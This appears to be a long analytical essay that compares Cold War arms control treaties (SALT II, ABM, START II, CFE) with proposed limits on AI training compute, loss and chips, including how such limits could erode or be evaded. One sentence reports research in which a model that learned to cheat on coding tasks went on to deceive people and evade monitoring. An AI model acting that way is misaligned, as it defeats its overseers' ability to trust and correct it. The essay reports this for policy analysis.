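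The best known was the 5 percent rule, which limited each country to one new type of light land-based missile. It covered features such as size and throw-weight, which the other side could estimate from photographs and flight tests. The SS-25 dispute showed how far two governments' figures could differ, however. The rule left out accuracy, so a country could fit a better guidance system without creating a new type.

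Explosive power could grow in the same way. Between December 1979 and February 1983, the United States replaced the 170-kiloton warheads on 300 Minuteman III missiles with 335-kiloton ones. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* assumes that improvements in Minuteman's yield and accuracy would fit within the SALT II limits.

The treaty set no matching limit on new types of submarine missile, and the estimated number of warheads on Soviet submarines doubled between 1979 and 1989. The treaty explains at most part of this growth, since the Soviet Union had started putting MIRVs on its submarines before the two sides signed.

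The cap on warheads per missile worked better. SALT II froze each existing land-based type at the largest number of re-entry vehicles already seen in its tests, which was four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Each side could use radar to watch for tests with more. The SS-18 was large enough to carry well over ten, but START I still listed it at ten in 1991, five years after the United States abandoned SALT II. The cap may partly explain why the number of Soviet warheads fell so far short of the projected 14,000, though the Soviet military may also have had little use for more.

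### Defences that nobody had invented

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two countries signed alongside the Interim Agreement in 1972, covered future technology as well as existing weapons. Article V, printed in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*, Agreed Statement D required the parties to discuss, in their standing commission, specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

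In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences based partly in space. Two years later his administration announced that the fifth article covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. On this broad reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space and needed to discuss limits only before deploying it. Supporters of this reading pointed out that the treaty defined a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They also argued that Agreed Statement D would be pointless if the fifth article already covered new technology.

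Opponents replied that the word "currently" made the list illustrative. They argued that the statement applied only to fixed land-based defences, which the treaty permitted in small numbers and which would otherwise have had no rule for new technology. This narrow reading is more convincing because it leaves neither provision redundant and matches what the Nixon administration told the Senate in 1972.

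The Reagan administration said it would keep to the narrow reading in practice, and Congress later withheld money for tests that went beyond it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supports the broad reading, complains that the narrow reading was preventing SDI scientists from building on their early results. The ban therefore had some effect even while the American government disputed its meaning.

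The ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory research. Smith had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied once a country began field-testing a prototype, which the other side had some chance of seeing. Research continued, as did work on defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators tried to distinguish the two kinds of defence by their performance in tests. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, a system with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt from the treaty's limits if its owner never tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Radar can measure these speeds and ranges, but not the purpose of a defence. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

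### The ban that came 23 years late

START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have eliminated MIRVs from land-based missiles. It left them on submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find and destroy. The ban would have been simpler to check than a warhead limit, because any land-based missile with more than one warhead would have been a violation.

By then, giving up MIRVs meant dismantling much of a force already in service. In 1989 an estimated 57 percent of Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with 20 percent of American ones, so Russia had more to replace. According to the Acronym Institute, the two governments later moved the deadline to the end of 2007 but agreed to deactivate the missiles due for elimination by the end of 2003, for example by removing their re-entry vehicles. Russia tied its ratification to the continuation of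 the ABM Treaty and abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

The United States eventually reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each without a treaty, while Russia deployed Yars, a new land-based missile that carries several warheads. A ban on MIRVs in 1969 would have required the two sides only to stop or forgo tests.

### Restricting AI research

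The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than any of these treaties by restricting research as well as its products. They fear that if only compute were capped, a single discovery could greatly increase capability with little warning. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but consider these necessary.

The ban would cover research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that could defeat the agreement's verification. It would allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues propose several ways to check it:

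- Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The draft assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.
- Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

An obvious objection is that research cannot be photographed the way a missile silo can. A government could not trust a MIRV until it had flown thousands of kilometres in view of foreign radars, but developers can first test an algorithm on very few chips. With the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored, a laboratory could test many ideas, completing about 50 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year.

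Small experiments don't always show whether a method will work in a large model, however, so developers would sometimes need a larger run to find out. The approved list is the closest thing in the draft to a ban on flight tests, because it applies when testing an idea takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. It would work only if inspectors could understand the code well enough to recognise a new method, even one disguised as an old one.

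Whistleblowers are a better safeguard against large secret projects than small ones. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year, a team of 200 would have a 13 percent chance of staying secret for the year, and a team of 20 would have an 82 percent chance. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems may automate AI research. A secret project would then need fewer people who could reveal it.

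They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, and suggest shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than this surveillance does. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is, whereas the surveillance would begin immediately.

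Huntington asked which kind of arms race was more likely to end in war, and thought frequent innovation was safer because neither side stayed ahead for long. His argument does little to address the concern of Scher and colleagues, who fear what the models themselves might do. Equality between the United States and China would not prevent that.

A government could also save a forbidden discovery for later. The Soviet Union could not rely on a MIRV it had never flown, but a state could develop a better training method in small experiments. It could use only approved methods in its larger runs and pass every inspection. If it then left the agreement, it could use the new method on chips it already had.

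## Estimating how fast algorithmic progress erodes a compute cap

A cap on training compute leaves developers free to look for better training methods. Effective compute measures what those methods add. It is the compute a developer would have needed, using the methods of some reference date, to train an equally capable model. If a cap allows C operations per run and methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap has an effective compute of

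E(t) = C × g^t

The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and tries two values of g.

| Years after the cap | Effective compute if g = 3 | Effective compute if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Better methods offset a cut in the limit after log(size of the cut) ÷ log(g) years. They offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months if g is 6 and about 25 months if g is 3. A training run at the cap could match DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, after seven months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to divide the limit by g every year.

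### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The value of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta used one training recipe for each generation. The estimates averaged 0.168. They could then use this value to calculate b for every model whose training compute they knew. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about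 6, each year.

The weak point is k, which rests on three families of four models each. Two of the families give a g of 4 or 5, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why. Their full range for g is 1 to 50. If g were 1, the cap would never erode, and if it were 50, algorithmic progress would cancel a tenfold cut in seven months. Their central estimate rises to 9 if they track the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

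A sixfold gain in efficiency also raises capability less than one might expect, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so on these figures progress would have been slightly more than half as fast under a freeze on compute.

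Other estimates of g depend on what was measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three in which compute or cost halves every six to eight months, making g about 3 or 4. The essay argues that they agree by coincidence. Two concern training and are misleading for different reasons, while the third concerns the cost of running models, which fell mostly because developers distilled large models into small ones.

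MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Its overall estimate for the next year is about 20×, lower than the figure in the title, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress may be the more relevant measure for the first years of a low cap, because dozens of existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP. Developers under the draft treaty would begin by catching up with those models, and could learn from their answers if the treaty allowed it.

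### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they had too little data to test it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some evidence against it, reporting that many past improvements lowered pretraining loss by more in larger runs.

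Researchers can look for this effect by testing well-known improvements on a small model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did this with a version of GPT-2 about a ninth the size of the original, and measured how much extra compute would be needed to reach the same loss without each improvement. Some methods clearly work at small scale. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

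If many algorithmic gains depend on large scale, estimates of g from the largest models overstate the gains available to a developer capped at 10^24 FLOP. If g is 6 at the frontier but 3 at the cap, a tenfold cut would last ten months longer than the frontier figure implies. Forethought also considers scale dependence moderate evidence that restricting research without limiting compute would fail, presumably because methods developers already know would save more compute as their runs grew.

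### Experiments need chips too

An important objection to the arithmetic is that g depends on compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips. A cap on the size of each run would do little to slow those experiments. It might even raise g, since a developer who can't use 100,000 chips for one large run can use them for thousands of small ones. A cap on all the compute that goes into improving AI, such as Dean and Larsen propose, would slow the experiments as well. As a test of their definition of capabilities work, Westover and Sheffield say that restricting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress.

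In the AI Futures Model, a computer model for forecasting AI development, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times, an assumption informed partly by interviews and surveys. On that assumption, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would make algorithmic progress 2.5 times slower. A g of 6 would fall to about 2 (6^(1/2.5)), and algorithmic progress would take a little over three years, instead of 15 months, to offset a tenfold cut in the training limit. Starting from a g of 3, it would take more than five years.

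With one forecaster's settings, the model also predicts what would happen if companies kept their chips but total compute stopped growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, AI that can take over a company's coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030, so progress after the halt takes about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the AI arrives in March 2031 instead of early 2030, less than a twofold slowdown. The later halt has a smaller effect because companies would have bought many more chips by then and would keep them. The ratios are more useful than the dates, which depend on when the forecaster expected the AI to arrive without a halt.

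Barnett (2025) provides the main contrary evidence. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s. The count weights every innovation equally, so it doesn't show how much of the efficiency gain would have remained under that limit, and the half that needed more hardware may include the most valuable ones. But it makes a g close to 1 hard to believe, even under a strict cap. Scher and colleagues' draft allows 16 unmonitored H100s, twice Barnett's limit.

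### Capping the loss instead

Another response to erosion is to set limits in a unit other than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing models by their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

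Such a limit would not erode in the way the first table shows, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss, and a developer who adopts it reaches the limit with less compute.

The proposal came with data on 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the faster fall may partly reflect that recent models were trained more heavily on code. Still, one would expect a sharp fall in loss if pretraining had started to improve quickly again.

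Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, gives the scores Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, which come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

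| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models went from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

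The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks they could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model is as capable as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether some changes to training count as cheating.

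Even honest developers would need a common way to measure loss. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If another company's software splits the same passage into 130 tokens and its model predicts the whole passage equally well, its loss per token is only 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this example. This is a simpler problem than the naval powers had with standard displacement, because everyone can run the models on the same text.

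The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Earlier Anthropic research found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

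### How much a loss limit would leave

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

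Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve at a fixed loss, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting for differences in tokens, he fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to their loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A limit on loss would therefore leave about 52 percent of the pace of improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

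Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies. If later training were the only way left to make progress, they would put more effort into it, and the pace would then exceed 52 percent. The pace could also be lower, because developers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and a limit that held back the closed models would leave those developers less to learn from.

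Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that post-training alone could produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Their other major worry is overhang, a stock of improvements that developers have found but can't yet use. If the limit ended, developers could very quickly catch up to where they would have been without it, and so could a single company that broke it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train.

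They would still welcome the limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. Every method they consider creates some overhang, and the delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That would make compliance harder to check, since an auditor can measure a finished model's loss but has to look inside a company to find an unused idea.

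Inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it, is outside both kinds of limit. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, or have it try many times and keep the best attempt. A model that writes 100,000 words of reasoning uses at least a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and none of this counts towards a cap on training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. But unlike a better training method, extra inference costs money each time the model is used, and a ceiling on a country's total chips would limit it.

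Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Many used far less. At a g of 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP three years after the order would have the same effective compute as a 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP run in 2023. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, which fits the view that a broad cap on experiments would do more than a limit on single runs.

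### Faster than cruisers or warheads

Reinforcement learning raised capability from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, much as MIRVs let the superpowers add warheads to an almost constant number of launchers. Gerard Smith warned in 1969 that a partial treaty would divert the arms race into whatever it permitted, which is close to Kaplan's third drawback. Inference is more like the cruiser, a separate class of ship whose total tonnage the Washington Treaty did not limit.

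Algorithmic efficiency grows much faster than warhead totals did. If g is 3, it grows by 200 percent a year, while the combined American and Soviet warhead total grew by about 6 percent a year between 1970 and 1989. Even from 1970 to 1972, when the United States was fitting MIRVs quickly, the American total grew by only about 23 percent a year. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because tripling effective compute adds less than 0.2 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, about a sixth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But diplomacy takes time, and seven years passed between the signing of SALT I and SALT II. Over seven years, a g of 3 multiplies effective compute by about 2,200.

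Training methods are also far easier to copy than ships or missiles. Navies had to pay for every cruiser, and the superpowers had to manufacture a bus for every MIRVed missile. A developer that finds a better training method can use it in all its later runs, and a rival that steals it can do the same without repeating the experiments. A state that broke a cap could therefore use discoveries made by companies still obeying it.

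## Guarding against relocation and relabelling: the CFE Treaty

A state can also weaken a ceiling without improving its weapons, by moving them to a place the treaty doesn't cover or assigning them to an organisation it says is exempt. The Soviet Union did both before any of the CFE Treaty's limits took effect.

### A treaty with a map

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for the two groups of states, but only on equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so tanks in Siberia or Texas did not count. Within that area, no single country could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined limit, which in practice restricted only the Soviet Union.

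With nothing but an overall ceiling, either side could still have massed its tanks along the German border. The treaty therefore set limits for zones as well. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) lists them for ground equipment in active units:

| Zone | Western territory | Eastern territory | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
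| Centre and inner ring | Adds Britain, Denmark, France, Italy | Adds four western Soviet military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| Centre and both rings | Adds Portugal, Spain | Adds the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flanks | Greece, Iceland, Norway, part of Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania and the Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

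The top three zones are nested, so each limit includes the equipment in the zones above it. A tank that moved from Poland to Moscow left the count for the centre without adding to the count for the larger zones. Equipment could therefore always move away from the front line, but could move towards it only if there was room under the limits for the zones it entered.

The treaty set a separate limit for the flanks. Without it, the Soviet army could have moved tanks from Germany to areas near the borders of Norway or Turkey. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Soviet Force Reductions* adds that Moscow deposited a map of its military districts when it signed, so that it could not change its obligations by redrawing the districts.

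### 57,300 items over the Urals

The treaty required each state to destroy or convert its excess equipment, and calculated the excess from what was in the treaty area when it was signed on 19 November 1990. Equipment moved out of the area before then was therefore exempt. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government reported how much equipment it had moved east since January 1989.

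| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet holdings west of the Urals, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 | 141,780 |
| Moved east before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Declared west of the Urals at signature | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 | 63,870 |
| Soviet maximum under the treaty | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 46,325 |

The Soviet Union would have had to eliminate about 95,500 pieces of ground equipment if reductions had been measured from its July 1988 holdings, compared with about 17,500 measured from the holdings it declared at signature. American officials had told the Senate to expect the destruction of some 100,000 items, but the final obligation, including aircraft and a later settlement, was about 23,000.

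The transfers were legal because the treaty had not yet been signed. The Soviet Union made them partly because Gorbachev had promised unilateral cuts in 1988 and Eastern European governments wanted Soviet troops out. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought that the Soviet military also wanted to avoid destroying its equipment. The committee saw no practical way to have prevented the transfers except by negotiating faster.

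Another possibility was to measure the cuts from July 1988, since American estimates for that date roughly matched the Soviet figures. Moscow might well have refused, because it would have received no credit for withdrawals that NATO had welcomed. NATO still got much of what it wanted. About 20,800 of the items went to units in the east, and the rest went into storage or served as replacements and spares. NATO's commander testified that organising the stored equipment into fighting units would take quite a while.

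The transfers also reduced inspections. The number a country had to accept depended on how many of its units and sites held equipment limited by the treaty. The Soviet total of such units and sites fell from about 1,500 to about 900, which cut the inspections due in the first four months from roughly 300 to 180.

American officials at first suspected that the Soviet declaration left out 20,000 to 40,000 items. Richard Kerr of the CIA explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991) that his analysts had followed the withdrawals through 1989, but when the pace increased in 1990 "we essentially lost our place". By the summer of 1991 the estimated gap was much smaller. About 3,000 items had arrived east of the Urals so late that they had probably still been west of them when the treaty was signed, and American officials were fairly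 confident that the Soviet Union had failed to declare another 800 or so pieces of ground equipment.

Kerr's best guess was that Moscow had declared the equipment it intended to have in the area once the treaty took effect. That would make the declaration inaccurate even though the transfers were legal. He thought the CIA could have tracked the equipment much more precisely if the treaty's inspections had already begun.

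### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet data also showed that the army had handed three motor-rifle divisions to the navy, some of them to a new coastal defence force. Moscow argued that the divisions' tanks were exempt because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also left out armoured personnel carriers belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles.

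| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Settlement of June 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Counts towards the ceilings |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Counts towards the ceilings |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt, but may not grow |

The other 21 signatories, including Moscow's own allies, rejected the naval argument. The treaty's third article counts all equipment of the five kinds in the area unless it meets a listed exception, and no exception mentions the navy. *Article III*, an official analysis, notes that the rule also covers equipment outside what a state chooses to call its conventional armed forces. The negotiators exempted naval equipment explicitly when they wanted to. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Inspections and Verification*, a separate declaration let each group keep up to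 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the ceilings.

The disputed naval equipment came to 3,738 items, about 8 percent of the Soviet ground ceilings and far less than the Soviets had moved east of the Urals, but the dispute held up the treaty for seven months. In February 1991 the American government said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow complied (Los Angeles Times, 1991). If Moscow could exempt three divisions by reassigning them to another service, it could later exempt others in the same way.

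In June the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) promised to eliminate another 3,738 items and to count all land-based equipment in the area "irrespective of assignment", apart from stated exceptions. Moscow never withdrew its reading of Article III, and it won some concessions. It could move part of the extra equipment east if it destroyed an equal amount there, and 753 of the vehicles only had to be converted into exempt look-alikes. Foreign inspectors could visit the naval units only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse.

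On the same day Moscow made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals, a quarter of the number it had moved, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the withdrawn equipment in sets that could equip whole units. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* describes how slowly the work went. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general said his country could not afford to finish, and that weather and neglect had made the equipment useless anyway. The other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display the weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers open so outside experts could see the damage.

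### The flanks after 1991

The deposited map stopped Moscow from redrawing its districts, but the Soviet Union broke up thirteen months after signature. Its four flank districts now lay in six countries, which divided the Soviet allowance. Russia's share for active units in the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts was 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces. The 700 tanks were about a tenth of Russia's overall tank limit.

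The North Caucasus had been an interior district, separated from Turkey by the Transcaucasus. Now it was Russia's southern border, next to unstable new states, and Chechnya had a separatist movement. The army also needed bases for units returning from Eastern Europe. In June 1993 the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, asked to exclude 400 tanks, 820 artillery pieces and 2,420 armoured vehicles from the flank limits. The number of armoured vehicles alone was more than four times what the limits allowed for active ones.

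Russia's neighbours had reason to be wary of the request. Richard Falkenrath's *The CFE Flank Dispute* (1995) describes it as an attempt to increase Russian forces in and near Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* argues that the flank limits were more than adequate in peacetime. Norway and Turkey, which the limits protected, objected most strongly to changing them.

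In December 1994 Russia sent troops into Chechnya, and by the spring its forces in the region were far above the limits. Russia still exceeded the limits on 17 November 1995, the deadline for all reductions. In May 1996 the parties agreed on the Flank Document, which mainly redrew the flank zone. According to *CFE Treaty*, it removed the Pskov, Volgograd, Rostov and Astrakhan areas from the zone, so that the original ceilings applied to a smaller territory, and gave Russia until May 1999 to meet them. In return Russia accepted more data exchanges and up to ten extra inspections a year.

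A senior American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* worried about the "sanctity of international commitments". The worry was reasonable, since Russia got a larger allowance after breaking the old one. But Russia had complained about the limits for more than a year before the war in Chechnya, and it was still within its overall ceilings. Refusing any change would probably have risked the inspections and the cuts elsewhere to defend a limit that made sense in 1990. The compromise did not secure compliance for long, however, and Russia broke the treaty's limits in Chechnya again in 1999.

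### Two ceilings for each country

By then the parties were replacing the treaty's two-group structure. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO in March 1999, but the treaty still counted their equipment in the eastern group. Their new national ceilings totalled 3,522 tanks, so the old way of counting was badly out of date.

The Adapted CFE Treaty, which all thirty parties signed in November 1999, gave each country two kinds of ceiling. Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, explains how they fit together:

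- A national ceiling covers everything a country's own forces have in the area, wherever in the area it is.
- A territorial ceiling covers all the ground equipment in a country, including that of foreign forces.

An American tank in Germany would count towards both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. NATO could therefore admit a new member without changing any ceiling, but it could not station other members' tanks there beyond the new member's territorial ceiling, except for temporary deployments and in some other cases.

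The new treaty never took effect. Russia had also promised in 1999 to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until it did, according to Deep Cuts' *Fresh Approach to CAC in Europe*. Russia ratified in 2004 and denied that ratification was linked to the withdrawals. The dispute had little to do with the size of the ceilings. In January 2002 the parties together had 116,638 items of treaty-limited equipment, about 29,000 fewer than the new treaty would have allowed.

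The delay created another gap in the treaty's coverage. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty's area when they regained independence in 1991, and the original text had no clause for new members. Lachowski expected them to join the adapted version once they were in NATO. When they joined NATO in 2004, there was no treaty in force that they could join, so alliance territory on Russia's border had no ceiling.

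Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. Kühn (2009), in *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul*, calls the treaty the most successful agreement of its kind and Russia its most relevant party. The United States and its allies kept applying the treaty among themselves, but in 2011 they stopped sharing data with Russia, which had already stopped sharing its own. Russia withdrew in November 2023, nearly two years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of the other parties then suspended the treaty, including the United States, Britain and France in 2023 and Germany and Poland in 2024, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

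### Buying and training before the deadline

Negotiations on a compute cap would give developers a similar reason to act before it took effect, but how they acted would depend on the rule. The CFE Treaty required states to destroy equipment above their limits, so the Soviet Union moved equipment out of the treaty area. A freeze at the number of chips each country has on the day of signature would instead reward buying more chips. A country that doubled its stock during two years of talks would double its ceiling.

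Negotiators could remove that reward by choosing a date before the talks began. They would need reliable figures for that date, as both sides had for Soviet equipment in July 1988. Sales records from the few makers of advanced chips might provide those figures, though resale and smuggling would introduce errors.

An earlier date would not stop developers from rushing to train models before a treaty takes effect. Almost two years passed between the signing of the CFE Treaty and its entry into force. In that time, a cluster of 13,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so to prevent a rush, its limit on new runs would have to apply from signature, or preferably from the start of serious talks.

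### Data centres beyond the Urals

Moving a training run abroad is much easier than moving a tank division. A developer can rent chips in another country, send them code and data over a network and copy the finished model home within hours. Bringing the stored Soviet equipment back as a fighting force would have taken months, and satellites would probably have detected the preparations. Excluding part of the world from a treaty's area of application therefore weakens a cap on compute much more than it weakened the cap on tanks.

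Chinese companies have used foreign data centres to get around American export controls, which stopped them from importing NVIDIA's best chips but not from renting them abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres. If they are right, a cap that ignored foreign data centres would miss a large part of some developers' compute.

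The American rule depends on both who uses the chips and where they are. A treaty could do the same by using the two ceilings of the Adapted CFE Treaty. Suppose companies from country G use 4 million chips at home and rent another 2 million in country H, where local companies use 1 million.

| | Country G | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used by the country's companies (national count) | 6 million | 1 million |
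| Chips on the country's territory (territorial count) | 4 million | 3 million |

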